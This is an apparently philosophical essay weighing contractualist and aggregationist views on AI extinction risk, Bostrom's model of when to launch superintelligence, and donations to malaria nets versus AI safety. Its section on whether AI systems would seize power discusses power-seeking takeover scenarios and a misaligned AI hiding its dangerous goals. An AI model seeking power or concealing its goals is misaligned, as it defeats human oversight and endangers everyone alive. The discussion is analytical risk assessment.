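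For a pluralist, then, humanity's final value can be a strong reason to reduce large risks of extinction, and may help explain why governments have a duty to do so. If humanity's survival were worth trillions of deaths, reducing these risks would also be an overriding priority for donors who can make only a tiny difference to them. Frick's argument doesn't require a figure that high, and a longtermist who chose one would have to answer Fanciullo's question about where it came from.

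## The risk an AI catastrophe poses to each person now alive

An AI catastrophe that ended humanity would kill the approximately 8.2 billion people now alive. The doubts about the claims of merely possible people don't apply to them, and their deaths would matter even if we didn't value humanity for its own sake. But an anti-aggregationist still has to ask how strong each person's claim is, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much we can do to prevent it.

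### How likely a catastrophe is

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026). Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 per cent, but thinks their answers probably reflect published polls.

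Other groups give higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50 per cent among people at a Harvard event on the subject, though worried people are more likely to attend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

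People can lose power without dying, so these figures may overstate the risk of death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful here because it covers deaths directly. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table shows their median estimates.

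| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" means that it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe gives each person a risk of death between 0.5 per cent (if a tenth of humanity dies) and 5 per cent (if everyone does). On the median forecasts, each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2050 is therefore between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if progress is slow, and between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 if it is rapid.

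We can't easily check such forecasts. In an earlier tournament, experts gave much higher estimates of AI risk than superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Their records so far therefore give us no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

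### Whether AI systems would seize power

One common reason for expecting a catastrophe is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would try to take it from us. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea do not establish the much stronger claim the argument needs, which is that many AI systems would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI system without the system doing whatever it takes to get it.

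Defenders often reply that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals we don't want them to have. Thorstad expects some misalignment but points out that it could be trivial. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a worse case, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it said no and gave the right moral reasons.

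That answer shows that developers no longer have to spell out every human value in a formula. It is weaker evidence about how a system would behave while working on a long task, when nobody is asking it about ethics. Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them. His paper concerns only one route to catastrophe, and people could use AI to make a biological weapon even if no AI system ever sought power. He gives good reasons to doubt one argument that the probability is high, but he doesn't argue that it is tiny. If his doubts led us to divide the forecasts for rapid progress by ten, each person's risk by 2050 would still be between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200.

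### What a joint effort could do for each person

The strength of these claims depends on how much we can reduce the risk. Governments and AI developers acting together might reduce it far more than one donor could, for instance by agreeing on safety tests that every developer must pass. The table shows how strong each person's claim would be if a joint effort lowered everyone's risk of death by various amounts. A claim to escape certain death again has a strength of 100.

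| Reduction in each person's risk | One person's claim | Expected deaths averted | Does the claim count against a certain death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 820,000 | Doubtful |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 8.2 million | Arguable |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 82 million | Probably |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 820 million | Almost certainly |

The last column applies Curran's Sacrifice Test to see whether you could permissibly refuse to run such a risk yourself to save a stranger. Road deaths give a sense of scale. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite about 41,000 deaths a year in the United States, or about 1 in 8,000 people. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is like ten months of an American's ordinary exposure to traffic, and it is hard to believe that you could permissibly let someone die to avoid that. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is like eight years of traffic, and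 people may disagree about whether you could refuse it. A risk of 1 in 100 is like a lifetime of traffic all at once, and few people would say that you must accept that for a stranger.

A reduction of 1 in 100 is possible on the forecasts for rapid progress, but 1 in 10 is possible only if the danger is much greater than the median expert thinks.

Each of these claims is to a reduction in risk of 1 in 100, which is 20,000 times the reduction of five in ten million that each of the 100 million citizens gained in Arthur's choice. More importantly for a partial aggregationist, this difference probably makes the claims relevant. If so, all 8.2 billion count, and together they are equivalent to 82 million claims to escape certain death.

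A government can have a duty to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe even when no single contributor does. Suppose that 20,000 projects each lower everyone's risk by 1 in 2 million. No single project gives anyone a relevant claim, but together they lower everyone's risk by 1 in 100. A government that can decide on all 20,000 therefore faces much stronger claims than a donor who can fund only one.

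Stricter views are less favourable to reducing AI risk. If a claim must be at least half as strong as its competitor to count, even a 1 in 10 reduction in each person's risk of death is too weak to compete with saving one patient from certain death. A strict non-aggregationist must also save the patient, even though reducing the risk would avert 820 million expected deaths. Judging claims ex post doesn't change this if the risk is correlated across people. Anyone who finds this verdict unacceptable has a reason to reject strict non-aggregation that doesn't depend on future people.

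Some safety measures don't require sacrificing anyone's life and only make people pay slightly more tax or wait longer for a new product. Even a strict non-aggregationist can support these, because a 1 in 100 risk of death is worse for each person than either of those burdens.

### The cost-benefit case for the present generation

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they derive a 17 per cent risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. Because the world population is under nine billion, an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe during that decade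 is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then recommend a set of measures for the United States, such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens and funding research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefits follow in four steps:

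1. Five billion deaths among nine billion people would kill five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million for each life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and we discount it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

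The $7 million comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley also think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, the benefits are more than five times the cost, and with less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, more than 20 times.

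The weakest step is the assumption about how much the measures would reduce the risk. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask us to picture a large set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement, and if the true figure were one in 2,000, the measures would not pay for themselves on the cautious calculation. We can also learn little from this result about AI alone, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same assumptions, however, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by only 1 in 65,000.

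Shulman and Thornley don't use the longtermist argument because they think it implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, if losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss. Voters would never accept that. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. Governments could then also fund measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, to the extent that citizens were willing to pay for them.

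Cost-benefit analysis adds up benefits across people. To assess the measures without relying on that sum, we can divide the totals by the US population of 330 million. The measures cost each American about $1,210 and give each a reduction in risk worth about $1,960, or about $1,570 if we count only the benefits to people already alive. A typical citizen therefore gains more than they pay, so we can justify the policy to them without mentioning anyone else's gain.

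Unlike the typical person, someone on a low income may need $1,210 more than a slightly lower risk of death, and someone dying of cancer gains almost nothing from the lower risk. A government could tax such people less. If this made everyone better off in expectation, no competing claims would remain, and an anti-aggregationist who judges claims ex ante should support the policy.

The result changes if the $400 billion would otherwise pay for treatments. A patient who will die without treatment has a claim about 1,800 times as strong as each American's claim of 0.055. A strict non-aggregationist must then treat the patient. A partial aggregationist must decide whether a risk equal to that of four or five years of traffic counts against a death. The source of the money therefore matters a great deal to anti-aggregationists, but it does not change the $646 billion figure.

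### Failing to reduce a risk and imposing one

A volcano threatens people whatever we do, but advanced AI is dangerous only if somebody builds it. A company that launches a system with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone imposes a risk on 8.2 billion people, whereas a government that ignores a volcano fails to reduce a risk that already exists.

Most people think our duty not to harm people is stronger than our duty to help them, and this applies to risk as well. Harry, who had to cross a road to save a choking child, could probably refuse if crossing carried a 1 in 100 risk of death. But he couldn't expose a child to the same risk just to get home sooner. A risk can be small enough that you must accept it to save a life, but still too large for anyone to impose on you for profit. The Sacrifice Test concerns the risks we may refuse to bear for others, so we can't use it to determine which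 risks we may impose on them.

We can't forbid people from imposing any risk on others, because that would rule out driving to work, which slightly endangers pedestrians. Driving seems acceptable because the risk from each journey is tiny and nearly everyone benefits from living in a society that allows it. An AI developer can't call a risk of 1 in 20 tiny, so to defend it in the same way they must show that each person has a great deal to gain.

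Developers could also reply that a less careful rival will build the same system if they don't. If so, one company's decision to build it may add nothing to anyone's risk, or even reduce it. But every company can make this excuse, and together they still impose the whole risk. The people they endanger can therefore object to the practice as a whole, even if they have little complaint against any one company. They can also ask their governments to regulate all the companies. A government that refuses would be failing to protect people from one another, which is usually a more serious failure than leaving them exposed to a natural hazard.

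### Bostrom's operation

The best defence of taking the risk is that it benefits the people who bear it. Bostrom (2026) develops this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

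In Bostrom's simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the risk of failure is x, launching immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

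These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. We could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that each person has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay lowers it by two percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime. The harms and benefits of waiting are then almost equal, and the best delay is only eight months. The table gives some of his other results.

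| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14 years for a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year. A reader found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

When Bostrom adds complications to his models, delays usually become longer if people care less about distant years, and they become shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better. He also expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have a system they can study, so he suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He stresses that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, since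 a badly designed pause could do harm.

The model assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which overstates how many people would die while we wait. That rate fits a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.76 per cent of the population. Suppose again that the risk from AI would fall from 20 to 18 per cent in a year. If we launch now, 1.64 billion people die in expectation. If we wait, 62 million die during the year and about 1.46 billion at the launch, so waiting saves roughly 110 million lives. This advantage would shrink as today's population aged, but it suggests that the best delay is well over eight months.

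### Objections from the patients

A developer can use Bostrom's model to justify launching an AI without adding up benefits to different people. If the launch improves everyone's prospects, the developer can defend it to each person separately. Whether it does depends on who would get the new medicine the AI makes possible.

A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that perhaps only billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Suppose you have a 1 per cent chance of getting the treatment and would otherwise live another 40 years. Your life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and the highest risk that would leave you better off falls from 97 to 25 per cent. If you had no chance of getting the treatment and gained nothing else, any risk would make you worse off. To justify the risk to everybody, a developer must therefore ensure that everybody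 will share in the benefits.

A second difficulty is consent. Jan Kulveit, another critic in the same discussion, objects that Bostrom's analogy leaves the timing of the operation to a planner and ignores what the patients want. Bostrom replies that a patient makes the final decision but needs to understand the options, and that we can study the options without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't justify a developer acting without asking anyone. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger in an emergency, but not on a conscious adult who refuses, even if the operation would be good for them.

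Some people do refuse to accept the risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the case for accelerating AI as abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's model might imply that he should accept a considerable risk, but competent patients can refuse operations their doctors recommend. But we can't require everyone's consent, because one person could then stop humanity from using a new technology. A vote would give everyone a say, though even Henning, who defends voting on whom to rescue, doesn't extend the idea to harming some people for the benefit of others.

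Bostrom's critics also argue that people care about more than their own lifespan. One of them recalculated the results assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Bostrom replies to such criticism that he wouldn't defend a concern for existing people alone as the correct view, only as part of a more complicated one.

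The same critic noticed that Bostrom's calculation treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone will die as equivalent to certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan horrifying. Bostrom answers that the calculation doesn't show that either is acceptable, and that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. That distinction might excuse a bystander or perhaps a government, but it is a weaker excuse for the company that launches the system, because the company isn't merely allowing something to happen.

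### The dying and the young

Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch, while young and healthy people can wait. He argues that if we give priority to the worst off, we should probably launch sooner.

We can measure these conflicting claims by comparing two options. Launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and launching in a year carries an 18 per cent risk. We assume that a successful launch saves everyone who is still alive.

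| Person | Risk of dying this year from other causes | Chance of surviving if we launch now | If we wait a year | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminally ill patient | 100% | 80% | 0% | 80 for launching |
| Frail older person | 10% | 80% | 73.8% | 6.2 for launching |
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 80% | 81.9% | 1.9 for waiting |

Anyone whose risk of dying this year is above about 2.4 per cent does better if we launch now. Most people's risk is much lower, so waiting saves more lives overall. But the terminally ill patient's claim to launching now is about 40 times as strong as the 20-year-old's claim to waiting. A strict non-aggregationist who judges claims ex ante must therefore favour launching now, even though this puts everyone's life at greater risk from a catastrophe and leads to about 110 million more expected deaths than waiting.

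A partial aggregationist who counts only claims at least half as strong as the strongest must also launch now. But under the Sacrifice Test, the healthy person's claim probably counts, since most people would say you may refuse to take a risk of almost 1 in 50 to save a stranger. Billions of such claims would then outweigh the patients'.

The comparison also leaves out the difference between saving people and endangering them. Suppose a drug would save a dying patient, but we can make it only in a factory with a 20 per cent chance of poisoning the whole town. The patient has a strong claim to our help, but surely can't demand that we open the factory. Similarly, a terminally ill person can ask us to search for a cure, but it doesn't follow that we may risk a healthy 20-year-old's life to find one.

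The 20-year-old may gain as well, since a successful launch could give both of them centuries of life. How much this matters depends on the value of those centuries. Bostrom considers the view that a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from living longer. If so, a launch would risk 50 valuable years of the young person's life for little gain, and the case for waiting would be much stronger. Bostrom rejects this view because people who are tired of life at 85 may be tired of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

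Better medicine from sources other than AI would make the conflict less severe, because fewer people would die while developers made AI safer. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk from AI is 80 per cent when the technology first becomes available, and the best length for a pause is about six years. If medicine had already reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best length would be 18 years.

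## A donor's choice between malaria nets and AI safety

A donor with $5,000 can choose which charity gets the money, but can't fund a national safety programme or decide when a company launches its AI. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* compares giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bed nets, with funding a project that slightly lowers the risk of human extinction. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author conclude that contractualists who give should generally choose the nets.

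*If Contractualism, Then AMF* defends only the conditional in its title, not contractualism itself. In the forum discussion of the paper, Fischer wrote that he had expected most readers to doubt the theory. He wanted to show that anyone who gives such views some credence probably shouldn't put everything into reducing extinction risk.

### The argument for nets

The argument has three steps:

1. Contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than a much larger number of trivial ones, as in Late Train.
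2. They should treat chances of harm in the same way. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, and we can protect either Amy or the others. Amy's claim probably comes first, although protecting the others would save two lives in expectation and protecting her would save half a life.
3. Nets greatly improve some people's chances, whereas work on extinction risk improves far more people's chances by a tiny amount.

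The second step assumes that we judge claims ex ante. For the third, Fischer and his co-author suppose that even merely possible people have claims. But a man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so any particular possible person will almost certainly never exist, which makes their claim minute.

For people alive now, the paper cites Toby Ord's estimates of a 1 in a million risk from asteroids and a 1 in 30 risk from the worst man-made danger other than AI. It multiplies these by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, which is how much people often assume a project can lower extinction risk. Multiplying is correct only if the basis point is a fraction of the original risk, in which case a 1 in 30 risk falls by 1 in 300,000. But the term usually implies an absolute reduction, which would lower everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000 without any multiplication.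 Neither figure accounts for the size of the donation.

The authors concede that work on AI would clearly beat nets if the risk to living people were high enough and the donor could reduce it enough. They doubt that most people's estimates meet these conditions.

They also propose a contractualist version of cost-effectiveness, on which donors should maximise something like "the relevant strength-weighted moral claims that are addressed per dollar spent" rather than expected value. To apply this measure, we need to know how strong each claim is and which claims count.

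### What a net does for one child

In May 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to supply nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) predicts that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Malaria kills about 0.88 per cent of the country's children under five each year, and nets there stay in good condition for around 18 months. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, effective protection lowers a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24 to 56 per cent, depending on the location.

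Over 18 months, a net therefore lowers a child's risk of death by between 0.32 percentage points (0.88 × 0.24 × 1.5) and 0.74 percentage points (0.88 × 0.56 × 1.5). GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* page on a December 2024 grant gives a similar result for Nigeria, where $1 million puts about 38,500 more young children under nets and averts about 170 of their deaths, a reduction in risk of 0.44 percentage points per child.

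A round figure of 1 in 200 fits both countries. If a claim to escape certain death has a strength of 100, each protected child's claim has a strength of 0.5. Protecting a child in Nigeria costs about $26, so $5,000 protects about 190 children.

### What the same money does for everyone alive

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists how much the main funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. The total is about $1.85 billion, which counts some money twice and excludes what AI companies spend themselves. Nobody knows how much a year of such spending lowers the risk of catastrophe. The table uses three assumed reductions, from one basis point (1 in 10,000) to a generous 1 in 100, and treats every dollar as contributing equally.

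| Donation | Fall in risk for each child given a net | Fall in each living person's risk if the year's AI safety spending lowers it by 1 in 10,000 | By 1 in 1,000 | By 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 370 million | 1 in 37 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 18.5 million | 1 in 1.85 million | 1 in 185,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 185,000 | 1 in 18,500 | 1 in 1,850 |
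| $1.85 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

For a donor with $5,000, a protected child's claim is at least 185,000 times as strong as any living person's claim to AI safety. The gap arises because $5,000 is about 1/370,000 of the year's spending on AI safety, while $26 determines whether a child sleeps under a net. On the same generous assumption, the whole year's AI safety spending does twice as much for each living person as a net does for a child, so the gap doesn't arise from AI being less dangerous than malaria.

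More money for AMF protects more children, as long as some still lack nets, without strengthening any child's claim, whereas more money for AI safety strengthens everyone's claim. A reader on the forum made a similar point by comparing grants of $100,000 with grants of $100 million a year, and added that nets may help some people much more than the average. If someone with a weak immune system has a 30 per cent chance of catching malaria and would then have a 50 per cent chance of dying, a net might lower their risk of dying by up to 15 percentage points.

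A full aggregationist would rank AI safety above nets. With 8.2 billion people alive, $5,000 for AI safety saves about two of them in expectation on the lowest assumption, 22 on the middle one and 220 on the highest, compared with 1.2 for nets. But the next $5,000 may do less good than the average if funders have already supported the best projects. Some safety work may also do harm, and Fischer thinks even mildly cautious donors who take this possibility seriously will lean further towards nets.

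The reader who compared the two grant sizes also asked whether AI might let people live for thousands of years, which would give everyone much more to lose. On Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, an average person would have about 35 times as much at stake as now. Multiplying the most generous result for $5,000 by 35 gives the equivalent of a risk reduction of about 1 in a million, still far below 1 in 200. A child saved from malaria might also live to enjoy the longer life.

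### The patient who beats the nets

The same reasoning seems to count against nets. In an example from the forum, Mary will die of a rare disease unless we spend $1 billion to cure her, which the whole population of the United States could pay for at $3 each. If AMF could spend the billion as effectively as GiveWell's latest grant, it would save more than 240,000 lives. But Mary's claim has a strength of 100 and a typical protected child's claim only 0.5, so a strict non-aggregationist must cure Mary.

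Fischer and his co-author's own example supports the same conclusion. They think Amy's claim probably defeats claims 1/50 as strong, and a typical child's claim to a net is only 1/200 as strong as Mary's.

One reader replied that we could treat any chance of death as relevant to any other. The children's claims would then add up and outweigh Mary's. Fischer welcomed this reply, but accepting it would mean giving up the verdict in Amy's case. If a claim of 0.5 counts against Mary's claim of 100, a claim of 1 must surely count against Amy's claim of 50, and the 200 claims would then outweigh Amy's. The reply also makes everyone's claim to AI safety relevant. The next table uses the middle assumption and supposes that one patient's treatment costs $1 million.

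| Use of $1 million | Strength of each claim | Total if every claim counts |
|---|---|---|
| Treat one patient | 100 | 100 |
| Nets for 38,500 children | 0.5 | 19,250 |
| AI safety | 0.00005 | About 440,000 |

If we consider only the strongest claim, we treat the patient, whereas if we add up every claim, we fund AI safety. We choose nets only if a 1 in 200 chance of death can be weighed against a certain death but a chance of about 1 in 2 million cannot.

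Curran's Sacrifice Test can support that combination. A 1 in 200 risk is about the risk of dying in traffic over forty years in America, and most people would probably say that you may refuse it even to save a stranger. Hardly anyone would say the same of a 1 in two million risk. So a partial aggregationist can defend nets against both rivals, though the exact cut-off may seem arbitrary, as the reader who proposed the reply saw. An ice cream surely counts against losing one second of life, and it is hard to believe that adding one more second could ever make it stop counting.

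### Which children have the claims?

The 1 in 200 figure applies to a child who gets a net because of the donation, but the donor doesn't know which children those will be. Suppose the 190 extra children could be any of ten million. Each then has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of being one of them, so the donation lowers each child's risk of death by about 1 in 10 million. This reduction is less than four times the 1 in 37 million that AI safety offers each living person on the generous assumption, and it also fails the Sacrifice Test.

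Fischer and his co-author accept that the pool of possible recipients is very large, but think it is enough that some of them gain more than anyone gains from work on extinction risk. But if we must help whoever gains most in expectation, very small benefits for people we can identify take priority over nets. If a child who dies loses sixty years of life, a neighbour's claim to a guaranteed extra week of life has a strength of about 0.03, more than 3,000 times that of each possible recipient's claim. One critic therefore suggested that ex ante contractualists should help needy people they know. Fischer replied that even a low chance of preventing death can outweigh many other benefits, and that people have stronger claims to cheap help than to expensive help. These points are reasonable, but they don't make up for a difference this large.

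Research raises a similar problem. Suppose we could certainly help A, but we are considering an investigation that would leave A, B and C each with an equal chance of being the one we help. A's chance would fall by 67 percentage points, while B's and C's would rise by only 33 each, so apparently we should not investigate. This reasoning would forbid the research GiveWell uses to find the best charities.

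Some of the children who will use the new nets in 2029 had not been conceived when GiveWell approved the grant. The reasoning about sperm and eggs implies that those children had almost no claim to a net, but few people would think it less important to protect them.

Judging claims ex post avoids these results. If $50,000 protects 1,900 children and each has a separate 1 in 200 chance of being saved by a net, the chance that at least one will be saved is more than 99.99 per cent. That child has a claim almost as strong as Mary's, whoever they are and whenever their parents conceived them. The argument doesn't extend to AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would kill people together. The ex post view therefore supports the report's conclusion better than the ex ante view its authors adopt. They mention that Curran reaches a similar conclusion ex post, and they think it useful to show that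 both views lead to it.

### A society of contractualists

Another critic on the forum asked how a society of contractualists would deal with climate change or the threat of war between great powers, since one person's efforts make very little difference to either. Fischer answered that we should ask what we owe people compared with the alternatives. He found it plausible that if we could help starving children instead, we don't owe it to anyone to work on the climate. The critic found this bizarre, because if everyone reasoned this way, climate scientists would leave their jobs to earn money for AMF.

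A third participant pointed out that AMF would soon run out of people who needed nets. That would free some money, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because there would nearly always be another identifiable patient with a strong claim.

People could do better by deciding together. If they jointly paid for the whole AI safety effort, each living person's claim to it might be as strong as a child's claim to a net. But a contributor who considered their own donation separately would still want to leave. Moving $5,000 from the common fund to nets would raise each person's risk by at most 1 in 37 million and lower the risk to each of 190 children by 1 in 200. The plan would last only if people judged it as a whole or made contributions compulsory.

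Scanlon's theory may allow this, because it evaluates principles that everyone could follow and not just single acts. People could reasonably reject a principle that let everybody neglect the climate, even if no single person's neglect mattered much. Fischer and his co-author simplify their argument by discussing claims instead of principles, and say this does no damage. One reader objected that choosing principles is much more central to contractualism than comparing claims to aid. The simplification seems to leave out something important in cases that require cooperation.

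### Giving some weight to each theory

Most donors are not certain which moral theory is true. Suppose a donor is 80 per cent confident in full aggregation and 20 per cent confident in a view that favours nets. Where they should give $5,000 depends on how they combine the two views.

The donor could follow the theory they find most likely and give everything to AI safety. Or they could divide the money in proportion to their confidence in each theory, giving $4,000 to AI safety and $1,000 to nets.

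They could also multiply the value each theory places on an option by their confidence in the theory, and choose the option with the highest total. With this method, a theory that assigns very large values can easily determine the choice. On the middle assumption, $5,000 lowers the risk by 1 in 370 million. If the danger is extinction and 100 trillion future lives are at stake, that saves about 270,000 lives in expectation. Even someone with only 1 per cent confidence in the longtermist sum would count 2,700 lives for AI safety, compared with 1.2 for nets.

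This calculation assumes that both theories measure value in lives, but a contractualist who thinks it wrong to neglect the children isn't just counting lives. To compare that wrong with 270,000 expected lives, we need an exchange rate between the theories, and neither provides one. If the wrong counts heavily enough, a small credence in contractualism could determine the choice instead.

Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool, a simulation in which delegates for different moral outlooks decide how to spend money on invented projects. Its researchers tried a parliament that roughly matched a survey of effective altruists and gave utilitarians two-thirds of the seats.

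| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the most popular theory | Projects against global catastrophes |
| Maximise value weighted by confidence | AI safety and the welfare of shrimp |
| Ranked-choice voting | The welfare of shrimp |
| Approval voting | A mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
| Divide the budget or bargain | The widest mixture |

The researchers warn that some views, especially those about what is permissible, are hard to represent in such a model. But the results support a limited version of Fischer's conclusion. Some credence in contractualism gives a donor a reason to diversify only if their decision method allocates some of the money according to a minority view or excludes an option that is unacceptable under that view.

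People also disagree about how much credence the ex ante view deserves. The critic who suggested helping people we know gives it almost no credence because of what it implies about the two missiles. Fischer calls that problem bad but not a dealbreaker, and prefers to look for actions that several imperfect theories support.

### Foundations, governments and careers

For a small donor who rejects aggregation, nets are usually the better choice if the children's claims count. A foundation is in a different position because it can fund a large part of a field. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, recently raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and $212 million of the new grant is for nets. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving is also allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks this year. If all of that went to AI safety, it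 would lower each living person's risk by about 1 in 1,850 on the middle assumption and 1 in 185 on the generous one. On the generous assumption, each living person's claim would be about as strong as a child's claim to a net.

A foundation could miss this by judging grants separately. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed 189 grants in 2025, worth $324.3 million in total, an average of about $1.7 million. On the middle assumption, an average grant lowers each person's risk by only about 1 in 1.1 million, which is too little to count against a death. The foundation should therefore assess its AI budget as a whole, while also checking that each grant contributes something.

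Governments can reduce AI risk across society in ways no donor could pay for, partly through rules that take no money away from patients. They also have special duties to their own citizens, whereas Fischer and his co-author doubt that shared citizenship justifies donors in helping compatriots who are much better off than the global poor. A government that funds AI safety protects its own citizens along with everyone else, so its hardest choice will often be between AI safety and its own hospitals.

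It is harder to split a career between causes than a budget. Suppose 2,000 people working for ten years would together lower everyone's risk by 1 in 100. On average, each worker would lower it by 1 in 200,000, which gives each living person a claim a thousandth as strong as a protected child's. If one of these workers instead took a better-paid job and gave AMF an extra $20,000 a year, the donations would protect about 7,700 children over the decade, so a comparison of claims alone favors changing jobs.

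Changing jobs may mean giving up work a person values and is good at, whereas someone who has already set money aside for charity loses nothing by sending it to AMF. Most people think morality leaves us some freedom to choose our work, even when another job would help others more. An anti-aggregationist can therefore allow someone to spend their career on AI safety and still say they should donate to AMF.
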